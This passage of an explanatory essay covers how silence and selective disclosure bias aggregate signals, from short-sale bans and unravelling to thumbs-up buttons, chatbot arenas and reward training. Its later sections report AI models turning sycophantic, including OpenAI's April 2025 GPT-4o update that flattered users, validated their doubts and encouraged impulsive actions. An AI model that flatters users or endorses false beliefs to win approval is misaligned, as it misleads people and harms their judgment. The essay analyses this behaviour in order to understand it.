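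Under a ban, traders who want to sell but own no share do nothing. The chance of a period without trade becomes 9/16 for a good share and 11/16 for a bad one, so the absence of trade is now mildly bad news and lowers the expected value to 0.45.

| What the dealer sees | Chance with shorting | Value with shorting | Chance under a ban | Value under a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 1/4 | 0.75 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
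| Sale | 1/4 | 0.25 | 1/8 | 0.25 |
| No trade | 1/2 | 0.50 | 5/8 | 0.45 |

The probability-weighted average is 0.50 in both cases. The ban halves the number of sales but adds no upward bias, because the dealer marks the share down a little every time nothing happens.

The ban does slow the dealer's learning. A period without a trade could mean that a sale was suppressed or that nobody wanted to trade, so it is weaker evidence than a sale would have been. In log odds, the dealer's estimate moves towards the truth 16% more slowly on average if the share is good and 25% more slowly if it is bad. Diamond and Verrecchia prove that, in general, a ban delays both good and bad news, and delays bad news more. Beber and Pagano's findings on the 2007–09 bans fit this result.

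Making short sales costly can have the opposite effect to banning them. If short sellers must wait for their money, people who need cash stop selling short, while people with bad news about the company carry on. In the example, a sale then becomes a stronger signal and lowers the price to 0.17 instead of 0.25, while the absence of a sale conveys nothing. A barrier that deters only ill-informed critics can therefore make the remaining criticism more informative. Diamond and Verrecchia doubt this effect dominates in practice, since most costs also deter some informed sellers.

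### The last price before a silence

In the model, the last recorded price can overstate a share's expected value when trading stops. Suppose the last trade took place at 0.50 and nobody has traded for five periods. Each period without a trade multiplies the odds that the share is good by 9/11, so its expected value falls to 0.45 after one period and 0.27 after five, while the most recent price in the data is still 0.50.

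Diamond and Verrecchia compare this excess to the one Miller described, but say it exists "only in the data". Nobody can sell at the old price, because the dealer has already lowered the quote. But a researcher who uses the last recorded price will find that shares tend to fall when companies announce their results, and may wrongly conclude that investors had been too optimistic.

Akbas (2016), in *The Calm before the Storm*, tested whether silence is bad news. Stocks with unusually low trading volume in the week before an earnings announcement had worse earnings surprises, and the effect was stronger where short-selling constraints were tighter. This supports the prediction but suggests that people do not fully correct for silence. Trading volume is public, so if earnings expectations had fully accounted for the low volume, it would not have predicted the direction of the surprises.

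### When caution lowers the price

The dealer in Diamond and Verrecchia's model cares only about expected value. *Asset Prices Under Short-Sale Constraints* (Bai, Chang and Wang, 2006) instead models investors who dislike risk. When a short-sale constraint keeps informed pessimists out of the market, the remaining investors allow for the missing bad news on average but become less certain how bad it is. This makes the share riskier to them, so they pay less for it.

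In this model, ignoring other holdings, an investor who will hold one share pays its expected payoff minus the variance of that payoff. To use illustrative numbers, if the expected payoff is 100 and the variance is 4, the price is 96. If hidden information raises the variance to 9, the price falls to 91 even though nobody's expectation has changed. A short-sale constraint also stops some investors from offsetting risks they hold elsewhere, which pushes the price up, so the net effect can go either way. When informed investors leave the market entirely, uncertainty jumps and the price can drop sharply without major news.

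### Unravelling

In these market models, the pessimists stay silent and everyone else takes their silence into account. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a stronger argument in 1981, that silence itself should disappear when the person holding the information wants to look good, as a seller does.

Suppose products come in four equally common grades, worth 40, 30, 20 and 10 to a buyer. Each seller has a certificate of their product's grade and can show or hide it, but cannot forge one.

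| Grades still hidden | What a buyer pays for a hidden grade | Sellers who would rather show theirs |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 25 | 40 and 30 |
| 20, 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | None |

If every seller hides their grade, sellers of the best two grades gain by showing a certificate. Once they do, the average value of the remaining products falls to 15, so sellers of the third grade show theirs too. A buyer who sees no certificate can then conclude that the product is worth 10, and sellers of the worst grade gain nothing by hiding it. Economists call this process unravelling.

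*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves the result for a salesman who has any fixed number of facts and may be vague but may not lie. The salesman could always reveal everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion than the full facts would. Because a rational buyer's opinions are correct on average and never too low, they are never too high either.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only some of the facts. The salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. Suppose a salesman has ten test scores and shows 91, 88 and 80, which average 86. A buyer who thinks the other seven are spread evenly between 0 and 80 will estimate their average at 40 and the average of all ten at 54. Showing only the best scores doesn't mislead this buyer, because he knows there were ten.

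These arguments hold only if readers know that the filter exists and how strong it is, can tell withheld news from news that never existed, and act on what they conclude. Real channels meet these conditions to very different degrees.

### Knowing about the filter and its strength

Stock-market investors should know that the filter exists, since about 70% of US mutual funds state in their regulatory filings that they are not allowed to sell short, according to research that Bai and colleagues cite. Product ratings usually show how many people rated the product, but seldom how many could have rated it and didn't.

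A filter's strength is harder to find out. In the button example, satisfied users pressed at four times the rate of dissatisfied ones, and recorded approval was 86%. A reader who knows the ratio can divide the recorded odds of 6 to 1 by four and recover the true approval rate of 60%. The same record would imply 75% if the ratio were two and 43% if it were eight. A reader who knows only that the filter favours praise may avoid being wrong on average, but cannot tell whether most users are satisfied.

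Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, studies a seller who holds a large set of results and can drop any of them. Suppose 500 of 1,000 results are favourable. The seller can drop 375 unfavourable ones and show the remaining 625, 80% of which are favourable. A reader who knew the original total would see that 375 were missing, but one who didn't know it couldn't rule out that the seller had a better product and less data. Gao shows that the seller gains more from withholding results as readers become less certain how much data the seller holds, and that outcomes approach those of full disclosure as this uncertainty vanishes. Sellers with good products and few results lose, because readers suspect them of withholding results even though they show everything.

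*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) applies similar reasoning to hedge funds that trade privately before they open to investors. In its model, investors do not know how long the private period lasted, so a fund can leave out poor early returns and pass for a younger fund.

### Withheld news and absent news

Unravelling also fails if some sellers have no information to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not harm the company's business. One of his answers is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, and a manager with no news cannot prove there is none.

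Suppose one seller in five has no certificate, and these sellers' products are worth 25 on average. Sellers of the worst grade, who are also a fifth of the total, can now stay silent and be mistaken for them. The worst grade is worth 10, so a buyer pays a silent seller 17.50, the average of the two groups. Sellers of the third grade still disclose, because their products are worth 20. The worst sellers receive 7.50 more than their products are worth, at the expense of the sellers without certificates, who receive 7.50 less.

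The general formula appears in Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes. Let p be the chance that a manager has no information, μ the average value, and F(T) the chance that a value falls below T. Managers disclose values above a threshold T, which equals what investors pay for silence:

T = [pμ + (1 − p) · F(T) · (average value below T)] / [p + (1 − p) · F(T)].

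The threshold rises with p but is always below μ, so only below-average news stays hidden. If half of the sellers in the example had no certificate, silence would be worth 21.67 and sellers of the third grade would hide as well. When values are normally distributed, greater dispersion moves the threshold proportionally further below the average but does not change the share of managers who disclose. The average disclosed value therefore exceeds the overall average by an amount proportional to dispersion, as in the simpler filters described earlier.

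Disclosure costs also stop the unravelling. If showing a certificate costs 6, a seller of the third grade would keep 14 after paying it, and so prefers to show nothing and receive 15 from buyers. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that when buyers cannot observe the cost, their uncertainty can lead sellers to disclose unfavourable news systematically. In practice, companies publish a lot of bad news. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that the standard models cannot explain how often managers forecast poor results. Managers may do this because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour.

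### Drawing the inference

A laboratory experiment can satisfy the other conditions, so that it tests only whether people reason correctly about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, did this with a game. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could show it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed higher. If both sides reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom assume, senders would show every number above 1, and receivers would take silence to mean 1.

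In an experiment by Jin and colleagues, senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when a number was withheld. Both sides also reported their beliefs. Receivers' guesses were strongly related to their stated beliefs, so their errors came largely from what they inferred, not from a failure to act on it. Senders predicted receivers' guesses accurately on average, and those who withheld more had beliefs that made withholding look worthwhile.

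To see how large such an error can be, suppose senders hide every 1 and 2 and show the rest. The hidden numbers then average 1.5, so 1.5 is the right guess when a sender shows nothing. A sender gains by hiding a 2 only if the receiver guesses above 2, which is at least half a point too high.

The finding applies to receivers who don't get repeated feedback. Investors get some feedback each time a company reports its earnings, but someone who picks a restaurant by its rating never learns what the customers who didn't rate it thought. Telling readers how the information was filtered may help. An earlier draft with the same title (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reported that receivers made better inferences when they saw how often senders disclosed each number, but the abstract of the 2021 version does not mention this result.

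### A biased figure and a biased belief

A careful reader can reach a correct belief even when the recorded figure is too favourable. In an example where a fifth of sellers have no certificate, the displayed certificates average 30 but the average product is worth 25, so the figure has an upward bias of 5. A careful buyer values the 60% of products with a visible certificate at 30 and the other 40% at 17.50, which gives the correct average of 25.

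A naive buyer who infers nothing from a missing certificate would pay 25 for a product without one. Sellers of the third grade would respond by hiding their grade too, so the buyer's error strengthens the filter. The average on display would rise to 35, and buyers would pay 29 for the average product, which is 4 too much.

A market price, unlike most other aggregates, depends on what its readers are willing to pay. When traders become more sceptical, the price falls, so it already includes their correction. An average rating is calculated only from the ratings received, so it doesn't change when readers discount it, and each new reader has to make the correction again. Diamond and Verrecchia's result is therefore a good reason to doubt that constraints always inflate share prices, but not a reason to think that an uncorrected average is accurate.

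### Which AI settings meet the conditions

Unravelling is most plausible when an AI developer decides whether to publish a model's score on a well-known benchmark that is cheap to run. Buyers can assume the developer has the score, so its absence from an announcement is informative. With approval buttons, however, the silent party is the user. A dissatisfied user who presses nothing gains nothing by being distinguished from satisfied users, so readers' scepticism will not prompt that user to give feedback.

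A training algorithm will not correct the button data unless somebody measures how much more often satisfied users press the button than dissatisfied ones and builds in the correction. If satisfied users press it four times as often, an engineer could correct for the difference by counting each thumbs-down four times.

Language models can also act as readers, for instance when they summarise reviews. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence from historical criminal trials and asked how likely the defendant was to be guilty. The larger models' answers correlated moderately with estimates from Bayes's rule. Because the models eventually saw all the evidence, the experiment tested how they weigh the evidence they are shown, not what they infer when some is missing.

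Readers of a public ranking of chat models may know that developers can withhold weak results, but not how many they withheld. The right correction for selection is zero if the top score was a developer's only attempt, but about two standard deviations if it was the best of 27 equally good versions.

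## Approval buttons and the users who do not press them

A product's interface determines which opinions its users can record. Someone who thinks an answer is wrong can press thumbs down if that button exists, but can't record that opinion on a page with only a like button. Each common design leaves out a different kind of negative judgment.

| Design | What a user can record | Negative judgment that goes unrecorded |
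|---|---|---|
| Like button alone | Approval | All disapproval, which looks the same as indifference |
| Thumbs up and thumbs down | Approval or disapproval | How bad the answer is, since a clumsy sentence and a dangerous error each get one press |
| One to five stars | A degree of approval | Mild criticism, if readers treat anything below five stars as a complaint |
| Forced choice between two responses | Which one is better | That neither is acceptable |
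| Choice with a "both are bad" option | Which one is better, or that neither is acceptable | Which of two bad responses is worse |

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes several of these designs in ChatGPT. In May 2023, each answer had thumbs up and thumbs down buttons, and users who asked for a new answer could also say whether it was better, worse or the same. By May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes showed two answers and asked which the user preferred. Neither comparison shows whether either answer was good.

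Cooper and Zafiroglu also point out that users could not change their feedback after sending it. A user who pressed thumbs up on a confident answer and learned a week later that it was wrong could not withdraw the rating. Because people often discover errors late, this limit probably preserves more mistaken approval than mistaken disapproval.

### Forced choices and "both bad" votes

A forced choice measures only relative quality. Suppose model A answers 20% of a set of questions correctly and model B, independently, answers 10% correctly. Voters pick the correct answer when there is exactly one and toss a coin otherwise. A alone is correct on 18% of questions and B alone on 8%. Voters toss a coin on the other 74%, so A wins 55% of the votes.

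Now suppose the models are right 90% and 80% of the time. Only A is correct on 18% of questions, only B on 8%, and A again wins 55%. The Bradley–Terry model gives A a lead of 0.20 in both cases. Its equation contains only the difference between two strengths, so adding the same amount to every model's strength does not change its predictions. The scores therefore cannot show whether all the models are good or all are bad, however many people vote.

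A "both are bad" button can supply this information if the scoring rule distinguishes those votes from ties. Voters who used it whenever both answers were wrong would press it on 72% of questions for the weak pair and 2% for the strong pair. Chatbot Arena, a public site now called Arena where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, has offered both a "tie" and a "both are bad" option. The analysis code that its operators released in 2023 counts either vote as half a win for each model. In the example, A then gets 18% plus half of 74%, which is again 55% for both pairs. A "both are bad" vote can even raise a weak model's score, because half a win against a much stronger opponent is better than the weak model's expected result.

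Discarding the "both are bad" votes creates a different error. A's share of the remaining votes would be 68% for the weak pair and 55% for the strong pair, so the same ten-point difference in accuracy would look larger between two weak models. To keep the information in these votes, a scorer could add an imaginary competitor that represents an acceptable answer. Each "both are bad" vote would count as a loss to that competitor for both models, and each "both are good" vote as a win for both.

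*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar site run by the French government, which had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. The site's ranking combines votes on whole conversations with reactions to individual messages in a Bradley–Terry model. Users can react to one message on its own, but the resulting scores are only relative, and Termignon and colleagues present them that way. They also warn that users choose whether to take part. The site may reduce the resulting bias by revealing the models' names only after a visitor gives feedback, since a visitor curious about the names has the same reason to respond whether the answers were good or bad.

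Language models acting as judges seldom declare a tie, even when they can. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) asked four open-weight models to compare answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. The models declared a tie in only 2–7% of pairs. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, they gave both answers the same score in 85–93% of cases.

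In another test, Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing answer of a pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of the direct comparisons and 9% of the judgments based on separate scores. A forced comparison can therefore turn a difference in style into a win. However, separate scores can miss small but real differences in quality.

### Why more presses do not help

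How to correct for missing feedback depends on why it is missing. If whether a user presses the button depends only on something the company has recorded, such as the topic, the company can correct the average by reweighting.

Suppose 80% of requests to an assistant are about programming and 20% are about cooking. The assistant satisfies 50% of the programmers and 90% of the cooks. Whether or not they are satisfied, 0.5% of programmers and 4% of cooks press thumbs up or thumbs down. Out of 10,000 requests, the company gets 40 presses from programmers and 80 from cooks. Of these 120 presses, 92 are thumbs up, or 77%. Weighting each topic's approval rate by its share of requests gives the correct figure of 58%.

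This correction fails if satisfied and dissatisfied users of the same kind press at different rates. Statisticians then call the data *missing not at random*, because whether an opinion is missing depends on the opinion itself. In the button example at the start, 10,000 users produced 120 presses up and 20 down. Many combinations of satisfaction and pressing rates fit that record exactly:

| Share of users satisfied | Satisfied users who press up | Dissatisfied users who press down |
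|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 0.29% |
| 60% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 1.33% | 2% |

Without an assumption about the silent users, the record shows only that between 1.2% and 99.8% of users were satisfied. The share is 1.2% if every silent user was dissatisfied and 99.8% if every one was satisfied, and having more users would not narrow this range.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) used a simulation to show how uneven pressing rates distort average ratings. They took a public dataset of model answers scored by GPT-4, treated the scores as the truth, and simulated users whose pressing rates varied with topic and satisfaction. The raw average of the feedback missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models with only vague assumptions about pressing rates missed it by 22 to 33 points, and a model that started with approximate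 pressing rates missed it by 4 to 13 points.

A company can count how many thumbs down it gets for each thumbs up, but that ratio depends on how many users are dissatisfied and how readily users press the buttons. To separate the two, the company needs outside information, such as a survey of randomly chosen users. Morandi and Viswanathan's argument that a company can get the necessary figures from its own feedback therefore seems too optimistic.

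### Learning from likes alone

A like button on its own makes the problem worse, because every label is positive. A program that learns only from liked answers can predict approval for everything, including nonsense, and fit its data perfectly. To learn anything useful, it also has to use the answers that received no likes, which requires an assumption about what a missing like means.

Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, made such an assumption for television recommendations. Their data showed which programmes each household had watched but not which ones it disliked. (Researchers call this a one-class problem, since the data contain only one kind of label.) They set a household's preference to 1 for each programme it had watched and 0 for every other programme. They then gave each of these values a weight of

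1 + αr,

where r is the number of times the household watched the programme and α is a constant that the researcher chooses. They found that α = 40 worked well, so a programme watched once had a weight of 41 and an unwatched one had a weight of 1. Their algorithm fits the preferences by minimising the weighted squared errors, plus a penalty that discourages extreme values. Silence therefore counts as weak evidence of dislike.

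To see what this does to a like button, take an answer that 10,000 people saw and 120 liked. Ignoring the penalty, the best single prediction of their preference is the weighted average

41 × 120 / (41 × 120 + 9,880) = 33%.

The prediction would be 1.2% with α = 0 and 83% with α = 400. The researcher's choice of α sets the level, and the true figure of 60% affects it only through the number of likes. A recommender needs only the order of the answers, which can still be correct if satisfied users are equally likely to press like whichever answer they see. A television programme that a household has never heard of gets the same zero as one it dislikes, so the method can underrate unfamiliar programmes.

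*Positive-unlabelled learning* can also estimate the level of satisfaction. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assume that every positive case has the same chance c of being labelled. For the like button, this means that the share of users who press like equals c times the share who are satisfied. If some answers satisfy everyone, their like rate is c. If c is 2% and 1.2% of users like an answer, then 60% of users must be satisfied with it.

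The estimate is too high for answers that make satisfied users more likely to press like. Suppose a flattering answer satisfies only 40% of users, but 4% of those satisfied users press like. Its like rate is 1.6%. If the method assumes that 2% of satisfied users press like, it estimates that the answer satisfies 80% of users. It then ranks the flattering answer above the plain answer that satisfies 60%, and a program trained on these estimates would learn to flatter.

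### Who leaves feedback on AI products

Feedback on AI products can be biased in either direction. Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco cite a language-model product whose feedback was 34% positive, although they estimate its true quality at 83%. If both figures are right, dissatisfied users were about nine and a half times as likely to give feedback as satisfied ones. However, the 83% is a corrected estimate that depends on assumptions about the users who gave no feedback.

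*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 programmers who used an AI coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks in 2025. The programmers pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on only about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Nam and colleagues also used a language model to look for opinions in the programmers' next messages. About 7% of turns contained a negative message and 1% a positive one. Human reviewers agreed with the model's labels for about 75% of the messages they checked.

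Nam and colleagues suggest that people complain in these messages because they need to correct the assistant to get a better answer, while praise gets them nothing. The direction of the bias can therefore depend on why people give feedback. Complaints will be common when they immediately help the user, but pressing thumbs down may bring no visible benefit.

The programmers who stopped using the assistant had tended to write more negative messages beforehand, although the correlation was weak (0.15). This suggests that negative feedback is also lost when dissatisfied users leave. Later averages no longer include them, so approval can rise even if nobody who stays becomes happier.

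Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were somewhat more likely than others to have pressed the thumbs buttons. Of the 78 respondents who had used none of ChatGPT's feedback features, 35% said they had not known about them. The sample came from social media, online forums and a paid survey panel, so it does not represent ChatGPT users in general. The survey suggests that feedback from the buttons overrepresents heavy users, who have presumably found the product worth returning to.

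In a passage quoted by National Review, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) reports that messages asking for information or advice got better ratings than messages asking ChatGPT to do a task. This pattern appeared both in direct user feedback and in the results of a program that estimates satisfaction from conversations. The agreement supports using the buttons to compare kinds of request, but it doesn't show whether overall approval is too high or too low.

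### When a bad rating has a cost

Ratings can be too favourable even when most people leave them. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) studies an online labour market where employers hire remote freelancers and rate them from one to five stars. About 82% of employers left feedback. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%. The version published in 2022 reports that ratings became more positive in all five marketplaces it covers.

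Ratings could also have risen because freelancers did better work, so Filippas and colleagues compared the public ratings with private answers from the same employers. In 2013 the platform began asking employers whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promised not to show their answers to the freelancer or to other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% publicly gave at least four stars. Employers who praised a freelancer in private almost never criticised that person in public. The platform later collected private scores from 0 to 10, and these fell on average while the public ratings for the same contracts rose.

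The private scores covered only a short period, so Filippas and colleagues also used employers' written comments. They trained a statistical model on early comments to predict each comment's star rating from its text, then applied it to later comments. The predicted ratings rose much less than the actual ratings. By this measure, lower standards caused more than half of the increase in ratings over six years. An earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), put the share at 35–45% or more. If employers also became more generous in their comments, both estimates are too low.

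Employers had reasons to give generous public ratings. The platform revealed both sides' ratings at the same time, so a freelancer could not retaliate with a bad rating, but could still complain or refuse to cooperate in future. Some employers also did not want to damage a freelancer's prospects. In a survey by the platform, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback.

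A constant reluctance to criticise would make ratings too high, but it would not make them keep rising. Filippas and colleagues attribute the rise to a change in what each score means. Four stars is a compliment when three is common, but once most freelancers have five, a four-star rating can lose someone work. Employers who want to avoid that give five instead, which makes four stars rarer and more damaging.

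A change by the platform tested this explanation. After collecting private scores for ten months, the platform began publishing averages of them, grouped so that freelancers usually could not tell who had given which score. The scores started rising immediately, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Employers became less candid once a low score could hurt the freelancer, even though their scores were largely anonymous.

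This pressure should be much weaker for a chat assistant, which cannot lose its livelihood or refuse to work with a critic. Filippas and colleagues suggest that a similar difference may explain why Amazon product ratings and Yelp restaurant ratings are more spread out than ratings of individual people. Their study is therefore strong evidence that people withhold criticism when it could hurt the person being rated or the critic, but weak evidence that thumbs-up rates for AI products are inflated.

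### YouTube's hidden dislikes

On 10 November 2021, YouTube announced that it would hide the number of dislikes on every video from the public while still showing the number of likes. Viewers could still press the dislike button, the video's creator could still see the total, and YouTube continued to use dislikes in its recommendations.

Suppose two instructional videos each have 6,000 likes, but one has 100 dislikes and the other has 4,000. Before YouTube hid dislike counts, viewers could see that 98% of the ratings on the first video were likes, compared with 60% on the second. Afterwards, they saw the same 6,000 likes on both. The number of views helps a little, since a low rate of likes may indicate a poor video, but it may also mean that the audience seldom rates videos. Viewers cannot treat the missing count as a warning, as buyers do in the theory of unravelling, because YouTube hides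 it on every video.

YouTube said it hid dislike counts because groups were using the button to attack creators, especially those with small channels. It said an experiment with hidden counts had reduced such attacks. The old totals were therefore also a biased measure of viewers' opinions. But hiding the counts also removed a legitimate reason to press dislike, to warn other viewers about a misleading or dangerous video. Some dissatisfied viewers may have stopped pressing the button as a result, which would make even the private totals more favourable.

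Volunteers responded with the browser extension Return YouTube Dislike, which estimates current dislike totals from archived counts and its own users' button presses. People who install a tool to see dislikes may also press the dislike button more readily than other viewers, so the estimates could make videos look less well liked than they are.

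## How training on approval turns a bias into drift

Training on approval changes the answers that users will rate next, so a small error in the feedback can grow with every round.

### Repeated filtering

The simplest way to train on approval is to let a model answer many requests, keep the answers that users approved, and train the next version to imitate them. Suppose half of the answers are agreeable, telling users what they want to hear, and half are plain. Users approve 55% of the agreeable answers and 50% of the plain ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 275 agreeable and 250 plain ones remain, so the next version will be agreeable 52.4% of the time.

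That looks harmless, but each round multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by 55/50, or 1.1. After ten rounds the odds are 2.6 times what they were, and 72% of answers are agreeable. After thirty rounds the figure is 95%. (This assumes perfect imitation and users whose standards never change.)

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, give the general formula, which is Bayes's rule applied to answers:

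new probability = old probability × chance of approval / average chance of approval.

Only the ratio between approval rates matters. If users recorded just one in fifty of their approvals, regardless of the answer, the company would need fifty times as many answers to end up with the same model.

Unequal pressing rates change the outcome. In the earlier example, 2.2% of all users pressed thumbs up for the flattering version and 1.2% for the plain version, although the plain version satisfied more people. Keeping only the liked answers multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.83 per round, so flattering answers grow from 10% to 70% of all answers in five rounds. With equal pressing rates, they would have fallen to 7%.

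### Reinforcement learning

Developers of chat assistants usually go beyond imitation and use reinforcement learning, which makes answers more likely if a reward model scores them highly. A penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Training then maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where β is the strength of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If the reward model overrates agreeable answers by an amount b, training therefore multiplies their odds by exp(b/β).

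Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose they choose the agreeable answer in 55% of pairs that are otherwise equal. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a reward difference of ln(55/45), or 0.20. For a model that starts out agreeable 20% of the time, the result depends heavily on β:

| Penalty strength β | Factor on the odds | Agreeable share after training |
|---|---|---|
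| 0.4 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

Longer training does not multiply the odds by more than exp(b/β), because the penalty is measured relative to a fixed starting model. But if each release becomes the starting model for the next, the factors multiply. At β = 0.2, three releases would raise the agreeable share from 20% to 83%.

### When the reward favours agreement

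In these examples every agreeable answer gets the same bonus. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, let rewards vary from answer to answer. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's view even though it is false. Take a request that contains a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward/β) over the endorsing answers and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. Training changes the endorsing share by

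p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀).

The term p(1 − p) also appeared in the formula for the approval button. If the starting model always corrects the belief, p is zero, so training has nothing to amplify.

Because of the exponential, a few very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while 95% of endorsing answers get 0 and the other 5% get 5. Corrections then get a higher average reward than endorsing answers, 1 compared with 0.25. Training with a strong penalty (β = 5) lowers the odds of endorsement by 11%, but training with a weaker one (β = 1) triples them.

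Strong objections can also outweigh frequent mild preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward gap between endorsing answers and corrections equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing answer. Suppose raters prefer the endorsing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is dangerous. Endorsing answers win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so they receive less reward on average than corrections. If the comparisons from the dangerous pair were missing from the data, the average would be +0.41 and training would favor endorsing answers.

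Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models favour endorsement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses endorsing that answer and 64 correcting it for each question, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing responses scored higher on average on 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several responses to each question and selected the one with the highest reward. Selecting from more responses made the chosen one sycophantic more often on the questions where the reward favoured endorsement, and less often on the others.

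They conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote a request also rates the answer, because that person may share the false belief and mistake the correction for an error. With approval buttons, the rater is always the person who wrote the request, whereas a developer that pays raters can give them other people's requests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained a model update on button data and had to withdraw it. OpenAI released the update, to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

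OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another of these changes added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses in ChatGPT, so the training used criticism as well as praise.

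In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

To see how a new signal can do this, suppose the primary signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and the button signal adds 0.5. With weights of 90% and 10%, the answer loses 0.22 points overall. With weights of 60% and 40%, it gains 0.02. Neither signal has changed, but training now favours flattery. (These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI's account gives no weights.)

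Before launch, automated evaluations of the update were mostly favourable. So were A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their behaviour with that of other users. No evaluation required for launch measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the test results over these impressions and launched the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. It later called this "the wrong call".

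After two days of monitoring, the company decided the model was not behaving as it should. Late on Sunday 27 April, it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI's shorter account adds that it would change how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but the company did not promise in either account to stop training on the buttons.

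### Missing complaints or a sincere preference

The two accounts do not report how many people pressed each button, so two explanations are possible. Users who disliked the flattery may have pressed thumbs down too rarely. The programmers Nam and colleagues studied complained mainly when they needed a better answer, and a flattering answer may annoy users without needing correction. If so, the channel was one-sided, and collecting the missing complaints would have helped. Alternatively, most users may have sincerely preferred the flattering version, and training on a symmetric channel would then have produced much the same model.

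The A/B tests give some evidence that users sincerely preferred the flattering answers, at least at first. Besides button presses, the tests covered side-by-side comparisons and how much people used the product, which doesn't depend on anyone pressing a button. But preferences can change with experience. In its shorter account, OpenAI blames too much reliance on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops. Someone might enjoy the first flattering answer but be tired of flattery by the twentieth. Their early thumbs up would have been sincere, but it would stay in the data after they changed their mind.

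Experiments that ask every participant for a rating can separate the two explanations, because nobody is silent. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments on advice about personal conflicts. The version in *Science* (2026) added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. In two of the three, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their conduct. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

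Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the two experiments from the preprint, they also said they were 13% more likely to use the sycophantic model again for similar questions. Sycophantic replies made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

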